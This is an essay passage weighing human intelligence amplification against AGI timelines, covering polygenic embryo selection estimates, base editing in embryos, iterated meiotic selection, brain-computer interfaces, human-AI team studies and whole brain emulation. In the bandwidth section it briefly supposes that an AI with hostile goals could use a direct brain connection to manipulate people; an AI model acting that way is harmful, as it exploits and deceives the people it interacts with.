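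Suppose a polygenic score explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ. Its standard deviation is then 15 × √0.12, or 5.2 IQ points, in the population, and 3.7 points among siblings. The best of ten embryos is therefore expected to be 1.54 × 3.7, or about 5.7 points, above the average one.

Better genetic scores and more embryos both increase the IQ gain from embryo selection, but with sharply diminishing returns. A score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain. Using a thousand embryos instead of ten also only about doubles it. (*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) gives an increase of 1.7 times, based on its simpler approximate formula.) If genes account for 80 per cent of the variance in IQ, the top of the range that paper considered, a score that captured all of it would add less than 15 points with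 ten embryos. A single round of ordinary embryo selection therefore can't produce strong amplification, however accurate genetic scores become.

### Why real gains would be smaller

Ten usable embryos, as in the example, is optimistic. A typical IVF cycle yields about five, which reduces the gain from 5.7 points to 4.3. Many transferred embryos also fail to develop into a baby, and the parents then have to use the second or third best. If half of all transfers fail, the expected gain falls to 4.1 points with ten embryos and to 2.4 with five.

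Scores also tend to predict less well within families than among strangers, a loss separate from the halved variance in the formula. A variant may be common among people who do well on tests because it is common in wealthy families or well-educated ethnic groups, even if it has no effect on the brain. Such a variant can't help predict which of two embryos from the same parents would score higher, because both would grow up in the same home. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a survey of the industry, explains that companies therefore have to test their scores on pairs of siblings.

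Genetic scores can be much less predictive among siblings than among unrelated people. Emily Merchant, a historian of science quoted by UC Davis, says the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings. That drop would cut the gain from selecting embryos by about 42 per cent. Scores for intelligence may lose less. One screening company's score lost only about an eighth of its correlation with test results when researchers compared siblings. Allowing for that loss, a couple with five embryos and a 50 per cent failure rate could expect to gain about 2 points.

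Merchant adds that the education score explains almost none of the variance among people of colour. Most of the DNA in these studies comes from people of European ancestry, and a variant that marks a useful stretch of DNA in one population may not mark it in another. The screening company's score worked better across populations than the one Merchant describes, keeping about 66 per cent of its effect among African American children and 59 per cent among East Asian American children, although the East Asian American group was small.

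These are averages, and parents who choose the highest-scoring embryo may be disappointed. Karavani and colleagues worked through an example with ten embryos and average parents, generously assuming that the score and the parents' own IQs together captured all the genetic influence. The chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, but the actual IQ could easily be anywhere from 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of falling below the population average. They also looked at 28 large families with an average of nearly ten grown children each. In most of them, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

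Nobody has yet chosen embryos for intelligence and then tested the adults they became. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic embryo screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from models rather than clinical outcomes. According to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026), professional organisations have called the screening companies' promises premature and reckless, while scientists are divided.

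### Estimates since 2013

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, an influential analysis announced in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) and published in a journal the following year, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. That estimate requires a spread among siblings of about 7.5 points, which means the score has to explain half of all the variance in IQ. No score came close to that then, and none does now. Shulman and Bostrom were asking what selection might eventually achieve, but they still expected its effects over fifty years to be significant rather than drastic, unless scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

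Karavani and colleagues estimated how much IQ parents could gain by selecting embryos in 2019. They used DNA from 919 young Greek men, paired the men at random as if they were couples, and simulated their embryos. Their genetic score explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ, and choosing the embryo with the highest score gained about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five. Progress Educational Trust reported that Shai Carmi, one of the team, thought larger gains might be possible "in 20 years or so".

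Companies are now promising larger gains much sooner. In November 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a start-up backed by Peter Thiel's investment fund, advertised a 14.3-point difference in predicted IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. This seems to be the gap between the highest and lowest embryos. If so, the top embryo is only about 7 points above the average one. Parents who did not select would expect an average embryo, so the predicted gain from selection is about 7 points. The larger figure appeared in headlines such as Komando's (2026) *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*.

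| Basis of the estimate | Variance explained | Spread among siblings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, actual score in 2019 | 4.3% | 2.2 points | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Worked example above | 12% | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Nucleus, if 14.3 points is top to bottom | 19% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The figures in the table come from the formula and don't account for any losses, so they differ slightly from the simulated ones. To reach the Nucleus figure, a score would have to explain about 19 per cent of the variance between siblings as well as between strangers.

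*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique of the industry, argues that no score built from common variants can perform that well. A large study of siblings found that such variants explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, which would limit the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 6 points. That is less than the 8 points by which a person's IQ score differs, on average, when they retake the test a month later. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an earlier cost-benefit analysis, put the limit at 9 points because it used a figure of 33 per cent from people who were not siblings.

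The limit of 6 points may be somewhat too low, because intelligence tests are noisy and DNA cannot predict the noise. The short reasoning test that many genetic studies use has a reliability of only about 0.6. If the 14 per cent came entirely from a test like that, the same variants would explain about 23 per cent of the variance in the underlying ability, and the limit would rise to just under 8 points. The screening company whose score held up well between siblings makes this correction, and its results imply a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos. Before the correction, its score explains 16.4 per cent of the variance among unrelated people, more than any previously published score. But the company has kept its method secret, so nobody else can check that figure.

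The disagreement between the 6-point and 9-point estimates matters a great deal to parents deciding whether to pay for a test, but much less for AI safety, since both figures are far below what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

### Editing embryos

Parents who select embryos can only choose among the combinations of genes that their embryos happen to have. Germline editing, which changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, could in principle add any variant.

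The best-known editing tool, CRISPR/Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos are bad at repairing such cuts. In earlier experiments, up to half of all cells gained or lost pieces of chromosomes or whole chromosomes. Base editors are gentler because they nick only one strand and change a single letter of the genetic code into another.

In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University showed that base editing works fairly well in human embryos (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*). The team edited PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and HBG1 and HBG2, which affect haemoglobin. When they injected the editor as RNA, 76 per cent of the cells they examined had the intended change in both copies of PCSK9, 68 per cent in both copies of HBG2, and 52 per cent in both copies of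 HBG1. The chromosomes carrying these genes stayed intact in every cell they checked, and they found no large deletions.

But none of the 19 embryos that received RNA in the development test grew beyond the first few cells. When the researchers instead injected the editor as a finished protein, eight of 25 embryos reached a later stage, and 61 per cent of the cells they sampled had the full edit at PCSK9. However, seven of the nine embryos they checked for differences between cells were mosaic, meaning that some cells had a different edit from others. A doctor who tests a few cells from a mosaic embryo can't be sure what the rest contain. The editor can also alter DNA at places that resemble the target, and AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) lists this unintended damage among the remaining problems.

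The New York Times (2026) reported that the team will next look for ways to avoid mosaic embryos and try editing embryos when they have about 100 cells, the stage at which clinics usually test them. Nucleus will support that work. Some geneticists fear that the work will lead to enhancement, and Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*).

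Enhancing intelligence this way would be far harder than correcting one disease gene. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, which would be generous for most variants, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits. If each edit succeeded in 61 per cent of cells, independently of the others, only about 0.7 per cent of cells would have all of any given ten edits. Researchers also don't know which variants to edit. A variant in a polygenic score is often a marker that people tend to inherit along with the one that affects the brain, and changing the marker would do nothing.

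### Repeated selection in the laboratory

The most ambitious proposals would therefore work mostly on cells, before making an embryo. Scientists could edit stem cells in a dish, discard those with mistakes, grow the rest and edit them again. Or they could turn body cells into eggs and sperm, a technique called in vitro gametogenesis that researchers have already used to breed mice. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes this technique as a priority for the embryo-screening company Herasight, because it could give parents many more embryos to choose from. But choosing the highest-scoring of a thousand embryos would add only about 12 IQ points if the genetic score explains 12 per cent of the variance in intelligence.

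Repeating the selection would be more powerful. Scientists would pick the best embryos, make eggs and sperm from their cells, combine those into new embryos and pick the best again. Each round would add to the last, and scientists would not have to wait for children to grow up between rounds. A variation called iterated meiotic selection skips the embryos. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, gives each one a random half of the parent's genes. Scientists would make cultured cells divide in this way, read the DNA of the resulting cells, fuse the best ones and start again. Because whole stretches of DNA would pass from cell to cell, scientists would not need to know exactly which variants matter, at least for the first few rounds.

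Benson-Tilsen thinks germline engineering is the approach that will work. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, his target for it is to create many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above the average. That would be an IQ of about 205, though the scale may not be meaningful that high. Only about one person in a trillion would reach this level by chance, and about a hundred billion people have ever lived.

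His estimate of what the method could deliver is much lower. He thinks that once scientists can induce meiosis in cultured cells, repeated meiotic selection could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months of work. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ correlates with IQ at slightly more than one third, so raising the score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

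A gain of 50 points would give a person from an average embryo an IQ of 150. The world has about 3.5 million people at that level, if its average is 100, and they have not solved alignment. If the embryos would otherwise have averaged 130, the result would be 180, which only about one person in 20 million reaches. The gain might therefore be enough for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan if the parents were already exceptional. To reach Benson-Tilsen's target from an average embryo, scientists would need either twice as much selection or a score that explains about half the variance.

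Even the 50-point gain depends on a long extrapolation. Researchers build polygenic scores from data on ordinary people, in whom the effects of different variants roughly add up. Nobody has had a score ten standard deviations above the average. The effects may stop adding up long before that, or variants that are harmless separately may cause illness together. If the score predicts differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, the gain shrinks in proportion.

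Benson-Tilsen argues that natural selection is too weak to remove all the slightly harmful mutations that each generation inherits, and that laboratory selection could be much stronger. This is a reply to the objection that evolution should already have made any easy improvement to the brain. It explains well why some gain is possible, but it doesn't show how much.

The main technical obstacle, according to Benson-Tilsen, is epigenetic. Chemical marks on DNA control which genes are active in a cell, and eggs and sperm carry special patterns of marks that an embryo needs to develop normally. A stem cell that has spent months in a dish lacks these patterns. Scientists don't fully understand what the right patterns are or how to restore them, and a mistake could produce a seriously ill child. One possible workaround is to use chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already carry the right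 marks, but this limits how much selection is possible.

### Changing adult brains

A treatment for adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and adults could consent to it. Benson-Tilsen estimates that gene editing in adult brains could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, and calls this estimate optimistic. The gene editor would have to reach a large share of the brain's neurons without damaging them, and many of the relevant genes act while the brain is growing. Nobody has yet shown that editing can raise an adult's intelligence.

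Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs as "weaksauce", along with brain training and better sleep. He cites no trials for this judgement, but it is reasonable. Stimulants such as caffeine can make people more alert, especially when they are tired, but beyond a certain dose they do more harm than good. Staying alert for longer is useful to a researcher, but it is very different from being able to understand ideas that were previously too difficult.

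He has also considered more speculative treatments, including signalling molecules that might restore a child's ability to learn and transplants of more than 100 million neurons. He doubts any of these would arrive sooner than enhanced children. Geneticists can learn which variants are associated with high intelligence from the billions of people already alive, whereas nobody has comparable data on treatments for adults. Adult treatments are also hard to test, because each experiment might take months or years, volunteers get better at IQ tests with practice, and animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it makes a person better at philosophy. He expects adult amplification to take decades unless someone funds it on the scale of the Manhattan Project, in which case he would probably leave his own field to join.

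### Would it arrive in time?

If the chance that AGI arrives in any given year is a constant *h*, the chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. No method of strong amplification exists yet, and a child would need about 20 years from conception to become a researcher. A more realistic minimum than 20 years is therefore 30, which allows only ten years to develop a method.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Years until AGI is more likely than not | No AGI after 20 years | No AGI after 30 years |
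|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 7 | 12% | 4% |
| 30% | 2 | 0.08% | 0.002% |

Legg's forecast implies a roughly 30 per cent chance each year that minimal AGI arrives. If he is right, and minimal AGI is the danger that matters, enhanced children will almost certainly be too late. If the yearly chance is 5 per cent, they have a reasonable chance of growing up in time.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that these methods are almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he still thinks they are worth speeding up. The formula shows how he estimates the benefit of a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50. The risk falls by the probability that AGI would have arrived between those two dates. If the yearly chance of AGI is 5 per cent, the reduction is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points, and if it is 10 per cent, the reduction is about 1 point. Either would be an enormous benefit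 from a small field of research. At 30 per cent, which is not among his examples, the reduction is less than one in a million.

The calculation assumes that AGI causes catastrophe if it comes before the rescue, and that the rescue always works. If each assumption has only a 50% chance of being true, the 5 points fall to 1.3. The calculation also assumes that extra funding can save ten years and that amplification does not make AGI come sooner, though Benson-Tilsen himself considers it a serious possibility that it would.

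The assumption of a constant yearly chance is more questionable. It means that if AGI has not arrived by year 40, it is as likely to arrive in year 41 as it was in year one. Most forecasters who expect AGI soon think present methods will lead to it within a few years, so in their view the chance is high now and would fall if those methods failed. Others might expect the chance to rise as computers improve.

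Someone who isn't sure which rate is right should average the probabilities that the rates produce, rather than the rates themselves. If the three rates in the table are equally likely, the chance of no AGI after 20 years is about 16 per cent, and three quarters of that comes from the possibility that the rate is 5 per cent. Someone who thinks AGI will probably come within a decade can therefore consistently support some work on amplification, as insurance against being wrong. This argument supports giving amplification a modest share of the money, but it doesn't justify relying on it.

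A pause would change the odds far more than faster biology could. If governments held the yearly chance of AGI to 1 per cent, the chance of going 30 years without it would be 74 per cent.

### Could AI speed up the biology?

AI might shorten the wait by doing some of the research. Benson-Tilsen points out that most of the remaining problems for germline engineering are in stem cell biology, where scientists can test many ideas on cells and animals and get results fairly quickly. AI systems could propose and analyse these experiments, and perhaps help work out which epigenetic marks an embryo needs.

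AI could not make children grow up faster. Suppose a safe method would take 15 years to develop without AI and three years with it. Including 20 years of childhood and education, the total wait would fall from 35 years to 23. If the chance of AGI arriving were 5 per cent each year, the chance that amplification arrives before AGI would rise from 17 per cent to 31 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it would rise from about 3 per cent to 9 per cent, and at 30 per cent a year it would still be only 0.03 per cent. Three years is probably too short anyway, because responsible doctors would want to follow the first few children for years before producing thousands more.

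AI that can do 15 years of biology research in three is likely to be close to AGI or to be speeding up AI research too. The yearly chance of AGI would then be higher in the scenarios where biology moves fastest. To gain from AI's help, people would need to build systems that are very good at biology but not yet dangerous, then stop advancing AI for two decades while the children grew up. If those systems could safely do the alignment research themselves, nobody would need the children for it.

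Adult treatments would benefit more, since no one would have to wait for a child to grow up. If AI found an effective treatment within a few years, alignment researchers who already know the field could be the first to take it. But AI would first have to discover what makes an adult brain more intelligent, and scientists would have to confirm the answer in human volunteers. It would still take months or years to see whether the volunteers had become better at solving hard problems.

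## Could people keep pace by joining with computers or moving into them?

Genetically enhanced children would need about twenty years to grow up, while computers improve every year. Some transhumanists therefore want to connect human brains to computers, so that people's abilities improve as computers do. Others hope eventually to run human minds on computers. Both proposals are mainly meant to help people keep pace with AI, which would require much more advanced technology than producing a few researchers who could align it.

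### The case for merging

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has the most ambitious version of this idea. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that during the 2030s microscopic devices will link the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. People would then think partly with AI, so Kurzweil does not expect a contest between humans and machines. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to send charged particles into the brain through the nose and control them from a cap containing magnetic coils. But the company is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up, as Oreskovic reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

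Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, argues that people communicate too slowly. In September 2026 he said that people can communicate at about 100 bits per second at most, compared with trillions for computers, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business-news report. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Musk said that even a friendly AI would find talking to people like talking to trees. He also said that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines.

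In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman argued for merging with machines to avoid conflict. He thought two species would fight if both wanted to be dominant and only one could be, so it would be better for everyone to be on one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and guessed that without one, humans would start digital intelligence running and then fade away. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media were directing people's attention and moods, and that it could take forms such as electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot.

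A merge could meet this broad definition without protecting anyone. Someone who becomes close friends with a chatbot, for example, has not gained any control over it. The argument from conflict also works only if every powerful AI belongs to a merged team. If a company can run a million AI agents that are not attached to anyone, merged people will still face a separate and possibly hostile species.

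In January 2026 Altman and five co-founders launched Merge Labs with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. The company plans to read brain activity with ultrasound, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Today's electrodes reach only a few millimetres into the brain and detect only the neurons near them, while ultrasound can cover almost the whole brain at a resolution of a tenth of a millimetre. To get a clear enough signal, the company wants to give neurons proteins that would make their activity visible to ultrasound, presumably through gene therapy. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a sufficient dose for one adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years.

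In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI said it invested because brain-computer interfaces would give people a more natural way to use AI. It did not present them as a protection against AI.

### What implants can do in 2026

A brain-computer interface links a person to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode can detect. When a paralysed person tries to speak or move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex still fire in patterns that depend on the intended sound or movement. Software learns these patterns while the person attempts sentences or movements that researchers have chosen. It can then infer from a new pattern what the person was trying to say or do, and a language model corrects unlikely words.

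The best results so far for speech come from Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In 2023 a surgeon placed 256 electrodes in the part of Harrell's brain that coordinates speech. Over nearly two years he used the brain-computer interface at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated almost 2 million words at an average of 56 per minute, according to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026). In controlled tests the system got over 99 per cent of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. In everyday use Harrell rated 92 per cent of sentences as accurate or mostly correct. Nature Asia's *Brain implant restores communication independence at home* (2026) notes that the study had only one participant and that carers still need some training to run the system.

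Some people with paralysis can type through a brain-computer interface by attempting finger movements. In a trial with two participants, one reached 22 words per minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, about as accurate as able-bodied typing, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Calibrating the device took as few as 30 practice sentences.

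Neuralink's implant works on the same principle, but a robot sews its electrodes into the brain on very fine threads. The first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years when he received one in January 2024. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a magazine profile with the same title as Altman's essay, that Arbaugh wanted to do ordinary things again, such as playing video games and sending texts, and hoped to help advance the technology. Vance adds that the idea of becoming a cyborg appealed to him just as much. Reuters reported that Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September.

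By November it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental. The trial is for people with ALS, and no company has permission to put such a device into a healthy person who wants to think faster.

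*From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), from the enthusiast site Tesla North, relays Neuralink's own figures, which include typing at 40 words per minute and a goal of 140. Within a week, one participant controlled a cursor at over 10 bits per second, slightly faster than most healthy people can with a mouse. This is remarkable for someone who cannot move, but it would give a healthy person almost no advantage.

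### Is bandwidth the bottleneck?

Musk assumes that people think faster than their fingers can type. In 2018 he said that Neuralink's purpose, from a "long-term existential standpoint", was a high-bandwidth interface that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote this remark and reply that thinking itself is slow. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second.

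A person's information rate, in bits per second, depends on how many alternatives the person effectively chooses among each second. An expert typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

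The same method allows a comparison between implants and ordinary speech or typing.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant typing, best participant in the two-person trial | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, company's figure | 40 | 3.3 |
| Harrell's speech implant at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal | 140 | 12 |
| Recommended speed for an instructional talk | 160 | 13 |

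Musk could reply that typing and talking both use muscles, so they can't show how fast the mind is. Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. There are about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a record holder who studied the cube for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second. These competitors typically spend about as long studying the cube as solving it, but solving would take much longer if their hands were the bottleneck. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

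The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough average. In Zheng and Meister's own survey, human tasks range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading at 28 to 45. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant company Paradromics, also puts the human limit below 50. Even Musk's figure of 100 is only twice that. The important disagreement is about whether a better connection would raise the limit.

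Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives a reason to think that implants would raise the limit only so far. An implant can pick up a word that someone is reading silently, or one they have thought of and decided not to say. Often only the user can separate these from the words they want to express. As implants detect more of what goes on in the brain, users have more to confirm or reject, so their own decisions become the bottleneck. Jiang also notes that all existing measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist unmeasured.

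Device makers sometimes quote much higher rates. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second for its implant, but that figure measures how much information the device can carry, not how much a person can choose to express.

Suppose an implant let a healthy person communicate at 50 bits per second, about four times as fast as someone giving a talk. If AI's capability doubles every year and the implant made people four times as capable, it would delay AI reaching any given lead over them by two years. This overstates the benefit, because communicating four times as fast does not make someone four times as capable. By Musk's own numbers, computers communicate about ten billion times faster than people, so if people became ten times faster, computers would still be about a billion times faster.

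His claim that bandwidth would improve alignment is also weak. A faster connection could help an AI learn what its user wants, which would be useful where the problem is misunderstanding. But AI companies already train their models on more human writing than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. The harder problem, as Hinton told his audience in Toronto, is getting a system that understands people to share their goals. A system with hostile goals could use a direct connection to the brain to manipulate people more effectively.

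### Screens and cyborg horses

Yudkowsky and Soares, who support making humans smarter for other reasons, think that any attempt to keep pace with AI is doomed. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares such an attempt to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would learn to build the car long before the horse.

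They also point out that screens already get information from the internet into the brain. The visual system is very good at taking in words. To do better than reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with everything the person already believes and can do, and scientists don't know how the brain stores any of this. Keyboards and mice are similarly hard to improve on for output.

Skills would be harder still to load into a brain. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into another person. The activity would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, and people normally develop that fit through practice. An implant might improve practice by giving better feedback, but could not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write factual knowledge directly into the brain.

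Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if scientists began to understand how the brain represents thoughts, AI researchers would use the incomplete findings before anyone could build a working implant. An AI could also copy any ability an implant gave people. For example, if a person could control ten computers at once by thought, an AI could control a million, thousands of times faster.

### More connections inside the brain

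The limit on communication does not rule out an implant that improves thinking itself, a possibility Benson-Tilsen discusses in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. White matter, the wiring that links distant parts of the brain, makes up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. Since this wiring uses a lot of energy, he infers that such long-distance communication matters for intelligence. Surgeons might therefore increase intelligence by adding artificial links between brain areas. Engineers would not need to understand the signals, because neurons adapt to new connections.

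Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect would take more than a million connections, whereas current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, a hundredfold increase would take about 46 years. Companies with hundreds of millions of dollars may well go faster, but current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. This may be acceptable with a few hundred electrodes in a paralysed patient, but not with millions in a healthy brain.

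Connecting two people's brains to each other might need only about a hundredth as many links, so Benson-Tilsen thinks it is worth trying and will probably be feasible soon. Two connected people could share impressions that are hard to put into words. But he isn't sure they would be much better at philosophy than two people talking.

Several groups are trying to avoid putting electrodes in brain tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which surgeons would lay laboratory-grown neurons on the surface of the brain. The neurons would grow into the brain, a camera or electrodes would read them, and light would write signals to them. Two of the twelve inventors left Neuralink to found another company in 2021, so the patent probably reflects an idea at least five years old rather than a recent breakthrough.

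The start-up Aleph, like Merge Labs, is working on ultrasound. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. It also includes a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, which Aleph made through the intact skull. The company hopes to infer neural activity from blood flow. This method may eventually show much more of the brain than electrodes do, but it may still be too slow for conversation because blood flow takes seconds to respond when neurons fire.

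### What does a person add to a capable AI?

People can work with AI without implants, so studies of human-AI teams offer some evidence about what a merger would achieve. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters. But chess programs have since become so much better than people that a player who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

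In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Teams did relatively well at creating content and badly at making decisions. Most of the AI systems in these experiments are now obsolete, and as AI overtakes people at more tasks, adding a person will make the result worse more often.

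Suppose, for example, that an AI answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 23 per cent of the questions, and the AI will be right on about five out of six of those. If the person can't tell which of them is right and sides with the AI in half of the disagreements, the team will be right 87.5 per cent of the time. Always accepting the AI's answer would raise that to 95 per cent, but the person would then contribute nothing.

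More recent experiments show that people working with a computer can do much worse than the computer alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people without them. Users often left out important symptoms, and they did not always recognise the right answer when a model suggested it.

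The users had plenty of time to type, but they left out symptoms because they did not know which ones mattered. A faster connection would not have solved that problem, although Musk could take these omissions as evidence that communication is the bottleneck.

The benefit of AI to programmers has changed quickly. The research organisation METR found in 2025 that AI tools made experienced programmers take 19 per cent longer on tasks. When it repeated the experiment, some of the same programmers seemed to take about 18 per cent less time with AI, but the estimate was very uncertain, partly because many of them no longer wanted to do certain tasks without it. Both experiments compared programmers working with AI to programmers working without it, so they are no evidence that a programmer will keep improving on what an AI could do alone.

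The time a person takes to check an AI's work is a separate problem. Suppose an AI spends nine hours on a project and a person spends one hour checking it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, its share falls to about five minutes, but the whole project still takes more than an hour. The team is about nine times faster, while an AI working unchecked is a hundred times faster. An implant that halved the checking time would help, but the person would still account for most of the delay. A company or an army in a race would therefore be tempted to stop having a person check the work, however good the person's connection to the computer was.

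People may still need to stay involved for reasons other than speed or accuracy. Somebody has to decide what the AI is for, and most people would want a human to approve a decision to go to war even if an AI had better judgement about military outcomes. These are reasons to make AI wait for people, which requires rules that rivals also follow, but they don't help people keep pace.

### Running a brain on a computer

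Whole brain emulation would avoid pairing a computer with a slower human brain by moving the person into the computer. An emulation simulates a particular brain in enough detail to think as that brain does. If it worked, it could run faster on better hardware and make copies of itself, as an AI can. A thousand copies of an exceptional alignment researcher, each running a hundred times faster than a living brain, could do 100,000 years of work in one year.

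Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the main steps in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Scientists would first preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and scan them with electron microscopes. Software would trace every neuron and find the synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. Scientists would then need a model of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, because an image shows a synapse's shape but not everything about how it works. Finally, a computer would run the model and connect it to a real or simulated body. The procedure would destroy the brain, killing the original person unless they were already dead.

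Scientists have published complete maps of the neural connections in a few small animals, including a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986 and an adult fruit fly with about 140,000 in 2024. A simple simulation based on the fly's map correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a similar model to a simulated fly body that could walk, groom and feed, although ready-made software handled the detailed movements. In 2025 MICrONS, a large American project, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, along with recordings from tens of thousands of its neurons made while the mouse was alive.

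A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly. When researchers at Harvard and Google scanned one cubic millimetre of human brain, the images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger. Computing power is less of an obstacle. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a simple model of a human brain would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that a model with more of each neuron's electrical behaviour would need about ten thousand times more. The fastest supercomputers reached the lower figure in 2022.

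A connection map may also leave out much of what makes a mind work. More than thirty years after scientists mapped the roundworm's connections, nobody had used the map to build a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. Benson-Tilsen argues that scientists partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second, but understand very little of the processes that last more than five seconds, which he considers necessary for thinking. An emulation without these slower processes might respond correctly to a flash of light but be unable to learn or follow an argument.

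*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, or fewer than 5,000 counting neighbouring fields. More money and help from AI could make the field grow quickly, since AI is good at tasks like tracing neurons through images. Even so, a human emulation looks very unlikely before 2035, the later end of the estimate for AGI's arrival based on Hassabis's forecast.

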